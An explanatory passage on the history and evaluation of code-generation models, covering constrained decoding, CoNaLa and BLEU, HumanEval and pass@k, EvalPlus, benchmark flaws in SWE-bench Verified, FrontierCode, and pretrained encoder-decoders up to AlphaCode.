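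The large pretrained models that came later write plain tokens and not trees. Researchers therefore moved the rules into a separate checker that works alongside the model, a method called constrained decoding. At each step the checker takes the text so far, s, and a candidate token, t, and determines whether any continuation could turn them into a valid program. If none could, the decoder sets the token's probability to zero and scales up the rest:

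```
P_c(t | s) = P(t | s) / Σ_(valid u) P(u | s)     if t is valid
P_c(t | s) = 0                                   otherwise
```

An ordinary compiler cannot check code as the decoder generates it, because it rejects unfinished programs. The text `open('f.txt',` does not parse, but it can be the start of a valid program. The checker has to allow it and then block the stop symbol until the bracket is closed.

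The formula also shows that a constraint does not change the ranking of the options it permits. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, a constraint that permits only the file modes `'r'`, `'a'` and `'w'` raises their probabilities from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20 to 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21. The most probable mode is still `'r'`, which is the wrong mode in that example.

How much a constraint can block depends on the facts behind it:

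| Snippet | Grammar | List of functions and parameters | Type system |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open('f.txt', 'a'` | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |
| `open_append('f.txt')` | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| `open('f.txt', 'a', create=True)` | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| `open('f.txt', [])` | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| `open('f.txt', 'w')` | Allows | Allows | Allows |

A type system assigns each value a type, such as number or text, and checks that functions receive values of the types they accept. In the table, every checker is assumed to work perfectly.

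### Lists of valid names

Limiting a decoder to a list of valid names is easiest where somebody already maintains the list. Synchromesh, a 2022 system that Miranda-Pena and colleagues compare with their own, constrained the output in SQL, the usual language for database queries. A database has a schema that names every table and column, so a decoder can use it to block a column that does not exist. But if a table has both an `order_date` and a `ship_date`, the schema allows either one, including the one the user did not mean.

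Many web services publish something similar, a specification of the addresses that programs may contact and the arguments they may send. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) automatically turned such specifications into constraints. They tested the constraints on 395 requests for four services, including Slack and Google Calendar. The constraints eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments. The number of correct calls rose by 209% or 143% on average, depending on how much of the call the model received at the start. These increases are from a low base, because models without the constraints got most of the calls wrong.

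As an alternative, Maninger and colleagues put the relevant documentation in the request. This raised correctness by 113% when the model had to write the whole call, but lowered it by 3% when the address was already provided, because models added parameters that the task did not need. Those parameters were often real, so a constraint that only checks whether a parameter exists would allow them.

For package names, the list of valid names is the registry. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, loaded the 706,618 names on PyPI into a checker that switches on only when the model writes an install command. Five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had invented 3% to 8% of the packages they recommended. With the checker they invented none, but their responses took 7% to 28% longer. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises with tests, did not change, as expected with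 the checker off during ordinary code. Retraining one model on valid names instead cut its rate of invented packages from 16.14% to 2.66%, but also lowered its HumanEval score from 72.6% to 45.7%.

Liu and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on the quality of the list. If someone has registered an invented name on PyPI, the checker allows it. The checker also skips `import` lines, so a program can still try to load a module that does not exist.

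Ordinary libraries are harder because their functions can appear anywhere in a program. Miranda-Pena and colleagues generated a grammar from the documentation of Python libraries and applied it to three small open models on three sets of problems. On one set, ODEX, invented features became rarer for all three models. For one model, they fell from 6.0% to 4.4% of answers. Results on the other two sets were mixed. The share of correct programs fell in six of the nine comparisons, and the average response time rose from 22.3 to 34.8 seconds.

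Part of the trouble was incomplete documentation, which made the grammar reject valid code. The grammar also recognised a library call only if the line contained the library's name. If a program imported `CountVectorizer` by itself, it could give it an invented parameter, `punctuation_pattern`, and the grammar would not reject it. In another case the constraint worked but the answer was still wrong. When asked for a horizontal stem plot, the unconstrained model used a parameter missing from the library's documentation. The constrained model used only real parameters, but it left out the one that makes the plot horizontal.

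### When blocking a token makes things worse

Constrained decoding can also push a model towards an answer that it had all but ruled out. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, give an example from PyTorch, a library for neural networks. The function that computes the rank of a matrix used to be `torch.matrix_rank`, and in newer versions it is `torch.linalg.matrix_rank`. For a program that used a newer version, a model gave these probabilities:

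| Function | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` (no longer exists) | 57.44% | 0% |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` (correct) | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` (exists, but does something else) | 0.20% | 57.70% |

Blocking the old name failed to put the correct one first because the decoder writes names in pieces. The piece `matrix` is valid, since several existing functions start with it, so the decoder picks it with a probability of about 60%. The checker blocks `rank` only after `matrix_`, when `rank` has 99.59% of the probability. The decoder cannot go back, so it scales up the small remaining probability, most of which belongs to `power`.

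Suppose a model writes five random bits, and the rule permits only `00000` and strings that start with 1. Without distortion, each of these 17 strings would appear about 6% of the time. But the first bit is 0 in half of all attempts, and the rule then permits only zeros, so `00000` appears about 50% of the time.

AdapTrack adds backtracking, so the decoder can return to an earlier token and choose again when the checker blocks most of the probability on a branch. In the PyTorch example, this cuts the probability of starting with `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%. Li and colleagues tested the method on 419 functions that had moved to longer names in a new version of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. The model Qwen2.5 Coder 7B wrote the right name 7.2% of the time without a constraint, 18.4% with one and 54.9% with backtracking. On 1,000 files of real code, the figures were 21.7%, 35.6%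 and 49.3%. Even with backtracking, about half of the calls were wrong, and the constraint ensured that these wrong calls were to functions that exist.

A call to `torch.matrix_rank` stops the program with an error that identifies the problem. If a constraint replaces it with some other real function, the program may run and return a wrong result, and anyone who relies on error messages may not notice.

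### Types

In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) built a checker for much of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. In one of their examples, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. The checker searches for operations that turn a number into text and finds `.toString()`, so it allows that and blocks the comma that would have ended the argument too soon.

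Types caused 94% of the compilation errors in programs that six open models wrote, and syntax caused 6%. On HumanEval, type constraints removed 74.8% of the compilation errors, while a perfect syntax checker would have removed 9.0%. On MBPP, a similar set of exercises, the figures were 56.0% and 4.8%. With type constraints, the typical program took 39% longer to generate on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP.

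The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5% on average. For the strongest model, Qwen2.5 32B, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval. The test setup also favored the method. The checker did not cover all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues first let each model write freely and applied the constraint only when the result failed to compile.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, repeated the experiment with the same six models and left the constraint on throughout. The models now passed their tests less often with it than without it in every setting, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two. For the weaker models the constraint often raised the share of programs that compiled, but not the share that were correct. These are the HumanEval results for the weakest and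 the strongest model at the least random setting:

| Model | Constraint | Compiles | Passes its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Off | 91.8% | 35.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | On | 90.7% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Off | 98.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | On | 90.9% | 72.3% |

The checker rejected too much valid code. It would have refused 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without the constraint. One reason is that it did not let a program use a function before defining it, which TypeScript permits. In one exercise, a model writing without the constraint called `isPalindrome` and defined it further down. With the constraint, the decoder wrote `is`, could not complete the name, and produced `isNaN` instead, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. Only about a third of Gemma 2 2B's programs were correct without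 the constraint, and the constraint did not improve that rate.

In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports the same failure with a different checker. Its constrained runs failed only when they never finished, while unconstrained runs typically failed because of invented variables or wrong syntax. Backtracking helps here too. With a type checker on HumanEval, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B passed 65.4% of the exercises unconstrained, 64.2% constrained and 69.2% with AdapTrack.

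The results of the two TypeScript experiments are compatible. Applying a constraint only after a program has failed to compile can do little harm, whereas a constraint that is always on can spoil programs that would have been fine. A constraint could not have helped Qwen2.5 32B much in any case, because 98.1% of its programs compiled without one. Only 82.3% were correct, so about 16% compiled but did the wrong thing, and no type checker would have detected those errors.

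To test a checker without gaps, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple format for configuration files whose grammar they could enforce completely. With the grammar enforced, the share of files that matched the reference exactly rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. It stayed at 62.5% for the newer Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion parameters. They then removed the optional space before an equals sign from the grammar. This space doesn't affect a file's meaning, but Qwen3-Coder-Next's score fell to 1.9% without it, mostly because the model ran out of time.

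Qwen3-Coder-Next gained nothing from the complete grammar because it already made almost no syntax mistakes. About 29% of its files parsed but still differed from the reference.

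## 2018 onwards: real questions and misleading scores

The first systems trained on material such as function descriptions and trading cards rather than real requests for code. Programmers post many such requests on Stack Overflow, and in 2018 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used them to build CoNaLa (Code/Natural Language), a dataset that pairs descriptions of what a programmer wants the code to do with short Python snippets.

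### Mining pairs from Stack Overflow

The title of a Stack Overflow question, such as "How do I check if all elements in a list are the same?", usually comes close to stating an intent. The code in the answers is messier, because a single block may import a library, define an example list, show two alternative solutions and print the result. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Mine Aligned Code and Natural Language Pairs from Stack Overflow*, labelled 527 Python pairs by hand. In almost 70% of them, the right snippet was only part of a block.

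To collect pairs of intents and code snippets automatically, the program uses a question's title as the intent. Every run of consecutive lines in an answer's code block is a candidate snippet if it parses, so a three-line block can give up to six candidates. Only about one in ten Python candidates matches its title, so a classifier estimates the probability of a match for each one. The classifier's inputs include the number of lines in the candidate and whether it is a whole block, contains an import, or comes from the accepted answer.

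The classifier also needs a measure of whether the code fits the title, so Yin and colleagues trained an encoder-decoder with attention on 33,946 titles and code blocks. They used it to compute the probability of the snippet given the title, and of the title given the snippet. These probabilities helped the classifier select examples for training later translation models.

The published dataset has 2,379 training pairs and 500 test pairs that people checked, plus 598,237 mined pairs, each with the classifier's probability. Annotators also rewrote the intents in the checked pairs to include names and values from the snippets. For example, "Copying one file's contents to another in python" became "copy the content of file 'file.txt' to file 'file2.txt'", to match `shutil.copy('file.txt', 'file2.txt')`. Without the rewriting, no model could predict which file names to use. But the annotators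 could see the code, so the rewritten intents are more complete than what people type.

The mined pairs contain mistakes. These are three that Yin and colleagues found among the classifier's top three candidates for a question:

| Title | Mined snippet | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "take the content of a list and append it to another list" | `list2.append(list1)` | Adds the whole list as a single item |
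| "Converting integer to string in Python?" | `int('10')` | Converts text to an integer |
| "Delete a dictionary item if the key exists" | `new_dict = {k: mydict[k] for k in keys_to_keep}` | Never defines `keys_to_keep` |

The first snippet appeared in the original post as an example of what not to do. The classifier still ranked it first because `append` matches the word "append" in the title. Training on such a pair rewards a model for writing plausible but wrong code. For the same number of pairs, Yin and colleagues' method made fewer than half as many errors as older methods that took whole blocks. They tested it mostly on popular questions, though, so pairs from obscure ones could be worse.

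### What BLEU measures

The official score for CoNaLa is BLEU, the measure of overlap that researchers had used for translation. It compares the output with a reference, here the human snippet, by counting the runs of one, two, three and four tokens that the two have in common:

```
BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)
BP   = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)
```

The term p_n is the share of the output's n-token runs that also occur in the reference. Each run counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a correct token beyond that does not raise p_n. The brevity penalty, BP, lowers the score when the output's length, c, is less than the reference's length, r. The score lies between 0 and 1, and many researchers multiply it by 100.

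If the reference is `open('f.txt', 'a')`, which has six tokens, a model could output `open('f.txt', 'r')`, which has the wrong mode. It could also output `Path('f.txt').open('a')`, which uses Python's `pathlib` library and does the same job as the reference once the program has imported `Path`.

| Length of run | Shared by `open('f.txt', 'r')` | Shared by `Path('f.txt').open('a')` |
|---|---|---|
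| 1 token | 5 of 6 | 5 of 9 |
| 2 tokens | 3 of 5 | 3 of 8 |
| 3 tokens | 2 of 4 | 0 of 7 |
| 4 tokens | 1 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| BLEU | 0.54 | 0 |

Neither output is shorter than the reference, so there is no brevity penalty. For the wrong line, the four fractions multiply to 1/12, and the fourth root gives a score of 0.54. The correct line shares no run of three tokens with the reference, so its score is 0. The destructive `open('f.txt', 'w')` also scores 0.54, while `open('f.txt', mode='a')`, which only adds the parameter's name to the reference, scores 0.41.

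Researchers often smooth the counts to avoid zeros. One method adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of each fraction for runs of two or more tokens. This raises the score of the correct `Path` line to 0.26, but also raises that of the wrong `'r'` line to 0.64. The score for a whole test set is less likely to be zero because it pools the counts from all the snippets before computing the fractions. Pooling doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that BLEU gives a wrong file mode no more weight than any other token in the same position.

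### An experiment on CoNaLa

Scores on CoNaLa started low. The organisers' encoder-decoder reached 10.58 BLEU out of 100 when trained on the checked pairs alone and 14.26 with 100,000 mined pairs added. In a Heidelberg master's thesis, *Neural Models for Source Code Synthesis and Completion*, Niyogi (2021) compared several newer designs and counted how many outputs Python could parse. Two of the entries below are versions of a model built from RoBERTa, a network already trained on English text. One of them was also trained on about 32,000 mined pairs before the checked ones.

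| Model | Outputs that parse | "Exact matches" | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent encoder-decoder with attention | 73 | 1 | 13.3 |
| Transformer | 138 | 2 | 15.4 |
| RoBERTa-based, without mined pairs | 277 | 3 | 17.0 |
| RoBERTa-based, with mined pairs | 425 | 5 | 18.9 |

The thesis gives the size of the test set as 500, but its score breakdowns add up to only 477 or 480 outputs. With 500 as the total, the share of outputs that parsed rose from about 15% to 85%. An "exact match" in the thesis is an output with a BLEU score above 0.9, so even the five exact matches may not be identical to the human snippets.

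The mined pairs evidently taught the model a good deal about the form of Python. They improved its similarity to the reference code less, although the number of outputs that scored above 0.5 rose from 45 to 78. An output can be correct without matching the reference, and nobody ran the 425 outputs, so we don't know how many did what the intent described.

BLEU and the number of outputs that parse can also rank systems in opposite orders. TranX, the grammar-based system from 2018, scored 25.1 BLEU in the same comparison, well above either RoBERTa-based model, but only 206 of its outputs parsed. That is surprisingly few for a decoder that builds only grammatical trees, and the cause may be the way its trees were converted back to text.

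Niyogi sorted the outputs into five groups by their BLEU scores, with labels that run from "totally wrong" to "exact match". The labels are unreliable. One intent was to sort a list of dictionaries, `mylist`, by the key `title`. The reference and the Transformer's output differ in one token:

```
mylist.sort(key=lambda x: x['title'])
mylist.sort(key=lambda x: x[1])
```

The second line would work if the list held pairs of values. It stops with an error on dictionaries that have a title but no key `1`. The formula above gives it a score of 0.81, which puts it among the "mostly correct" outputs.

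Correct code can also score badly. For the intent "Check if all elements in list 'myList' are identical", the reference is `all(x == myList[0] for x in myList)`. The second choice of the RoBERTa-based model without mined pairs was `len(set(myList)) == 1`, which removes duplicates and checks that one item is left. This works for an ordinary non-empty list, but its BLEU score without smoothing is 0. The model's first choice was the same line with `mylist` in place of `myList`. Python is case-sensitive, so it would report an undefined name. CoNaLa contains this first-choice line exactly, as the snippet for a similar question.

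The reference is sometimes worse than the model's output. For the intent "Convert unicode string 's' to ascii", the reference is `s.encode('iso-8859-15')`, which uses a Western European encoding that includes accented letters. The Transformer generated `s.encode('ascii', 'ignore')`, which produces ASCII by dropping every character that ASCII lacks. This may not be what the questioner wanted, but it is closer to the request than the reference is.

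### What the wrong outputs looked like

One intent asked for a program to download a file from `url` and save it under `file_name`. The recurrent model answered:

```
file_name = requests.download(url)
```

`requests` is a real library that programmers use to fetch things from the web, but it has no function named `download`, so the call is a hallucination in the narrow sense. The invented name is the one a reader would expect from the request. For the same intent, the Transformer chose the right function, `urllib.request.urlretrieve`, but filled in a web address and a file name that the user had never mentioned, so running the line would have requested someone else's file.

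For a similar intent, the RoBERTa-based model also wrote `requests.download(url)` when it was not trained on the mined pairs. When it was, it wrote `r = requests.get(url)`, which uses a real function and matches the reference. A single case proves little, but this one fits Kalai and colleagues' account of rare facts, since a model trained on more examples of a library has less to guess.

Another test intent was almost the running example: "Open a file 'output.txt' in append mode." The Transformer's answer opened a different file, `test.txt`, and opened it for reading:

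```
with open('test.txt', 'r') as f: myfile.read()
```

It also named the open file `f` but then read from `myfile`, which the line never defines, so it combined two common idioms that do not fit together. The recurrent model also produced `test.txt` and a reading mode, but it used the reserved word `try` as a variable name, so its line would not even parse.

The hardest mistake to notice came from the intent to remove the last comma from a string `s`. The Transformer wrote:

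```
s.replace(',', '', 1)
```

The final argument limits the number of replacements to one, but `replace` works from the left, so the code removes the first comma. It turns `'red,green,'` into `'redgreen,'` instead of `'red,green'`. A user who tries it on `'red,'` gets the right result because that string has only one comma.

### Running the code instead

A test settles most of these cases more reliably than any comparison of text. For the running example, a test can put a word in the file, open the file with the generated snippet, write a second word and check that both are there:

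```
with open('f.txt', 'w') as f: f.write('old')
with SNIPPET as f: f.write('new')
with open('f.txt') as f: assert f.read() == 'oldnew'
```

Both `open('f.txt', 'a')` and `Path('f.txt').open('a')` pass. With `'r'` the second line raises an error, and with `'w'` the file contains only `new`, so the check in the third line fails.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made this the standard way to score code generators. They wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each problem has the first line of a function, a description of what the function should do, and tests, 7.7 on average. They wrote the problems by hand because their model, OpenAI's Codex, had trained on a large part of GitHub, which contains solutions to many published exercises. They ran the generated programs in an isolated environment because untested code can damage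 the machine that runs it.

For four randomly chosen problems, Chen and colleagues also plotted the BLEU scores of Codex's programs, separating those that passed the tests from those that failed. The two groups overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. The researchers concluded that a better BLEU score may not mean that more of the code works.

Because a model can write many different answers to one request, they reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples passes all the tests. To estimate it, they drew n samples for each problem, counted the c samples that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

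```
pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a model writes five samples and two of them pass. For k = 2, there are C(5, 2) = 10 ways to pick two samples, and C(3, 2) = 3 of those contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. Pass@1 is 2/5, or 0.40. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut of calculating pass@2 from pass@1, as 1 − (1 − 0.40)² = 0.64, is biased. They used 200 samples for each problem.

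Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Success rates varied widely between problems. A single sample passed 90% of the time when the task was to add 1 to each number in a list, but 0.5% of the time when it was to undo a simple scrambling of letters.

The figure for 100 samples assumes that somebody has tests and uses them to pick the winner. A person who asks an assistant for a snippet usually has none. Chen and colleagues measured what happens then, with a version of Codex that had trained further on correct functions:

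| How to choose an answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Take one sample | 37.7% |
| Take the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, out of 100 | 44.5% |
| Take a sample that passes the tests, out of 100 | 77.5% |

For about a third of the problems, at least one of the model's 100 attempts was a correct program, but selecting by the model's probabilities gave a wrong one. Selecting by total log-probability, the quantity that training maximises, could be slightly worse than choosing at random.

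### When the tests are too weak

Wrong code can pass a weak test. If the test above had started without a file, `'w'` would have passed it too. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found many such gaps in HumanEval. Problem 58, for example, asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted the elements but then, in its last line, turned them into a set, a Python collection that does not keep its items in order.

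The function passed every original test because the set happened to come out in ascending order. For example, the lists `[4, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2, 4]` give 2, 3, 4. When both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`, the set comes out as 8, 1, 6, which is not in ascending order.

To find such inputs automatically, Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus. It first shows ChatGPT the reference solution and asks for about 30 inputs that are likely to cause trouble. It then varies these inputs mechanically, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It runs both the generated program and the reference on each input, and any difference counts as a failure. This raised the average number of tests from 9.6 to 764.1 for each problem. (The 9.6 differs from Chen and colleagues' 7.7 mainly because four problems run their checks on about 100 random inputs.)

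Scores fell for nearly all of the 26 models on the new tests. GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%, so roughly one in seven of their programs that had passed the original tests was wrong. The ranking also changed. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, did no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the new ones.

Liu and colleagues then looked for a small set of tests that would catch nearly as much. Tests chosen to run every branch of the reference solution lowered GPT-4's score only from 88.4% to 86.0%, while tests that had already caught mistakes by other models lowered it to 78.7%. Different models apparently tend to fail on the same inputs, which probably makes it less useful to have one model check another's code.

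HumanEval's own solutions were not safe either. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of the 164, including ten with faulty logic. One was meant to check whether a date is valid:

```
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the function rejects the 31st of every month, including 31 December. Brackets around the two conditions on `day` would fix it. An expert wrote this line for a benchmark that measures correctness, and none of the original tests exposed the error.

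Pass@k is still used despite these problems. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a system for generating code in several languages, uses HumanEval's formula as its main measure. It also computes CodeBLEU, which adds comparisons of syntax trees and data flow to token overlap, but only to track progress during training.

### When the tests reject correct code

By 2024 the main benchmark tested repairs to real software instead of single functions. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code. Its repair has to pass tests that failed before the problem was fixed, as well as tests that already passed. Three developers reviewed each problem before it entered the set.

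In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped to create the set, gave it up. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and most of the flaws were in the tests:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded one particular implementation. A repair to the code checker Pylint had to include a function named `get_annotation`, because the tests imported it by that name. The problem description never mentioned it, so many valid repairs failed.
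- In 18.8%, the tests covered more than the description. One problem in SymPy, a mathematics library, described a single fault in a function, while its tests also checked the repair of two others.

The audit picked hard problems, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the best model at the time had solved 80.9%. Many of the leading models' answers that were still marked wrong may therefore have been correct. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, had earlier put the error rate at 5–10% in its description, *SWE-bench Verified*, which now carries the label "Flawed".

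The second problem was that models had seen the answers in training, since the projects and their fixes are public. When OpenAI tested three leading models, each could reproduce the human-written fix or details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the fix, including the line numbers. In another task, the tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not mention. GPT-5.2 added it after stating in its reasoning that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

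A model would normally have to guess a name that appears nowhere in the request, so a benchmark that rewards the right name measures memory. The flawed tests and leaked answers also reinforce each other, because a model that has memorized the original repair can pass tests that a correct repair written independently would fail.

### Asking whether a maintainer would accept it

FrontierCode is a newer benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that models have shown they can write correct code and that the open question is whether the code is good. Their standard is whether the people who maintain a project would merge the change, meaning accept it into the shared code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, grading combines tests that the model cannot see with a list of requirements written by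 a maintainer. These cover whether the change behaves correctly, breaks anything else, is clean, and follows the project's conventions.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, October 2026), the current version, adds security fixes and work on speed, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those of version 1.1. A solution that fails any blocking requirement scores 0. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the requirements. Between versions 1.1 and 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra's from 53.3% to 42.8%, and Gemini 4 Argon's from 47.5% to 26.3%.

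These percentages are not comparable with pass@1. Because partial credit counts, a score of 45.5% does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes. The requirements also depend on the judgement of particular maintainers, and Cognition has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents. Still, the benchmark covers mistakes that HumanEval could hardly detect, because a HumanEval problem describes the whole task in a few lines. Cognition reports from its work on Devin that models have trouble inferring users' intent and respecting unstated constraints.

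## 2020 onwards: pretrained encoder-decoders and what replaced them

The best models in Niyogi's CoNaLa experiment started from a network already trained on English text. From 2020, researchers extended this idea to code. They first trained a model on millions of functions without accompanying requests (pretraining), then fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of intents and snippets. Almost all of these models were Transformers.

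### The Transformer

In a recurrent network, information travels along a sentence one word at a time. The Transformer, a design from 2017, lets each token draw on the others directly. It multiplies each token's vector by three sets of learned numbers to produce a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another give a score for the pair, and the scores determine how much of each value goes into a weighted average. KC and Morrison give the formula:

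```
Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d_k) V
```

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. The softmax turns scores into weights, as in the older attention mechanism.

For example, if each key has 64 entries, multiplying the query for "append" in "open the file f.txt in append mode" by the keys might give 24 for "mode", 16 for "file" and 0 for each of the other five words. Dividing by √64, which is 8, gives scores of 3, 2 and 0, and weights of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.03 each. Without the division, "mode" would get more than 99.9% of the weight. The model adds the weighted average to the old vector for "append". The new vector carries information about files and modes, which helps the model distinguish this "append" from the Python function that adds an item to a list.

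An encoder-decoder Transformer uses this operation in three places:

| Attention | Queries come from | Keys and values come from |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention in the encoder | The request | The whole request |
| Self-attention in the decoder | The code so far | The code so far |
| Cross-attention | The code so far | The whole request |

Cross-attention connects each new piece of code to the words of the intent, as the older mechanism did. The decoder's self-attention covers only earlier tokens because the complete correct snippet is present during training, and the decoder could otherwise copy the answer.

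Attention by itself ignores word order, so Transformers add information about each token's position. Otherwise the encoder could not distinguish "convert int to string" from "convert string to int". Because a Transformer does not compute each token's state from the previous token's state, it can train on all the tokens of an example at once, which made pretraining on hundreds of gigabytes practical. When generating code, the decoder still writes one token at a time.

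### Repairing damaged code

CodeBERT, an early pretrained model for code, consisted of an encoder only. As Ahmad, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Unified Pre-training for Program Understanding and Generation*, point out, anyone who wanted such a model to write something had to add an untrained decoder and find many pairs to train it on. Their own model, PLBART, pretrained both halves on 470 million Java functions, 210 million Python functions and 47 million Stack Overflow posts. The training program damaged each text, and PLBART had to output the original:

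```
Damaged:   def addThreeNumbers(x, y, z): return ____
Restored:  def addThreeNumbers(x, y, z): return x + y + z
```

One gap stands for five tokens here, so the model also has to work out how much is missing. Other kinds of damage hide single tokens or delete them without leaving a gap. In one Java example, the missing pieces included the keyword `new` and the method name `printf`. The loss is the familiar one, with the damaged text f(x) in place of the intent and the original text x in place of the snippet:

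```
L(θ) = − Σ_x log p(x | f(x); θ)
```

This kind of training does not require written requests. The function name `addThreeNumbers` serves as a request, and the model learns how English words relate to code by restoring the missing sum. But many gaps have no such clue. In `open('f.txt', ____)`, nothing determines the mode, so the model gets the lowest loss by matching how often each mode occurs on GitHub. Pretraining therefore also teaches a bias toward common code, which can later outweigh a word in the request.

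*CodeT5* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gave special treatment to identifiers. *A Syntax-Guided Multi-Task Learning Approach for Turducken-Style Code Generation* (2023) describes the model's four pretraining tasks: restoring missing stretches of text, labeling each token as an identifier or not, restoring a program's identifiers after all of them have been masked, and translating in both directions between code and its description. For the example above, the third task would require the model to recover the original names from something like `def A(B, C, D): return B + C + D`. A model that does this well has learned what programmers would call a function that does a given job. The same skill presumably makes an invented name such as `open_append` sound right.

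### PLBART, CodeT5 and CodeT5+ compared

The usual test for these models was CONCODE, in which a model has to write a Java method from its description and the surrounding class. The dataset has 100,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Niu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Pretrained Models of Source Code by Re-pretraining*, later repeated the comparison using the same data and settings for nearly all models. The CodeGPT-adapted model in the table is decoder-only. These scores are only of historical interest.

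| Model | Results from | Exact match | BLEU | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent encoder-decoder, no pretraining | Ahmad and colleagues | 3.05 | 21.31 | 26.39 |
| CodeGPT-adapted | Ahmad and colleagues | 20.10 | 32.79 | 35.98 |
| PLBART | Ahmad and colleagues | 18.75 | 36.69 | 38.52 |
| CodeGPT-adapted | Niu and colleagues | 19.22 | 32.86 | 35.03 |
| PLBART | Niu and colleagues | 17.65 | 35.76 | 37.46 |
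| CodeT5 | Niu and colleagues | 19.92 | 37.09 | 41.16 |

Pretraining made a large difference. PLBART matched the human code exactly in 17.25% of cases even after fine-tuning on only 10,000 of the 100,000 examples.

It is less clear how encoder-decoders compare with decoder-only models. In the original results, PLBART had far more pretraining data than CodeGPT. Niu and colleagues removed that advantage, but they declined to compare the two architectures because their encoder-decoders had twice as many parameters as the decoder-only model. CodeT5's lead over PLBART may also partly reflect differences in pretraining, since CodeT5 was the only model they did not pretrain again.

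Ahmad and colleagues inferred from CodeBLEU scores that PLBART's code was more often syntactically and logically correct. Similarity scores are weak evidence for that claim when none of the code was run. The paper does show that exact matching was sometimes unfair to PLBART. In one case, PLBART put the final `return` in an `else` block and the human programmer did not, which makes no difference to the result.

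*CodeT5+* (2023) describes a successor to CodeT5 that can run with or without its encoder. For code completion, its developers gave the encoder only a fixed marker and supplied the existing code as the start of the decoder's output, which uses about half of the parameters. When the request is in words, the encoder can also retrieve similar code snippets for the model to use. The largest version, with 16 billion parameters, solved 35.0% of the HumanEval problems with one sample per problem, compared with 28.8% for Codex two years earlier.

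### AlphaCode

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) was an encoder-decoder for programming contests. A contest problem is a long text with a few example inputs and their correct outputs. According to Yang and colleagues, DeepMind kept the encoder because it would help with these long descriptions. AlphaCode trained on 715 GB of code from GitHub and then on problems from the contest site Codeforces. It answered a problem in four steps:

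1. The model wrote up to a million different programs.
2. The system ran them on the example inputs and discarded every program that gave a wrong output, which was about 99% of them.
3. A second model wrote further inputs, for which nobody knew the correct outputs. The system ran the surviving programs on these and grouped the programs that behaved identically.
4. It submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all.

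DeepMind reported that AlphaCode solved 34.2% of held-out problems this way. In simulated entries to ten Codeforces contests, each with more than 5,000 participants, it ranked on average within the top 54.3%.

The third step is the clever one, and the running example shows how it works. Suppose the model has written five candidates, the example test writes the word "new" to f.txt in an empty folder, and the extra input is a folder where f.txt already contains "old":

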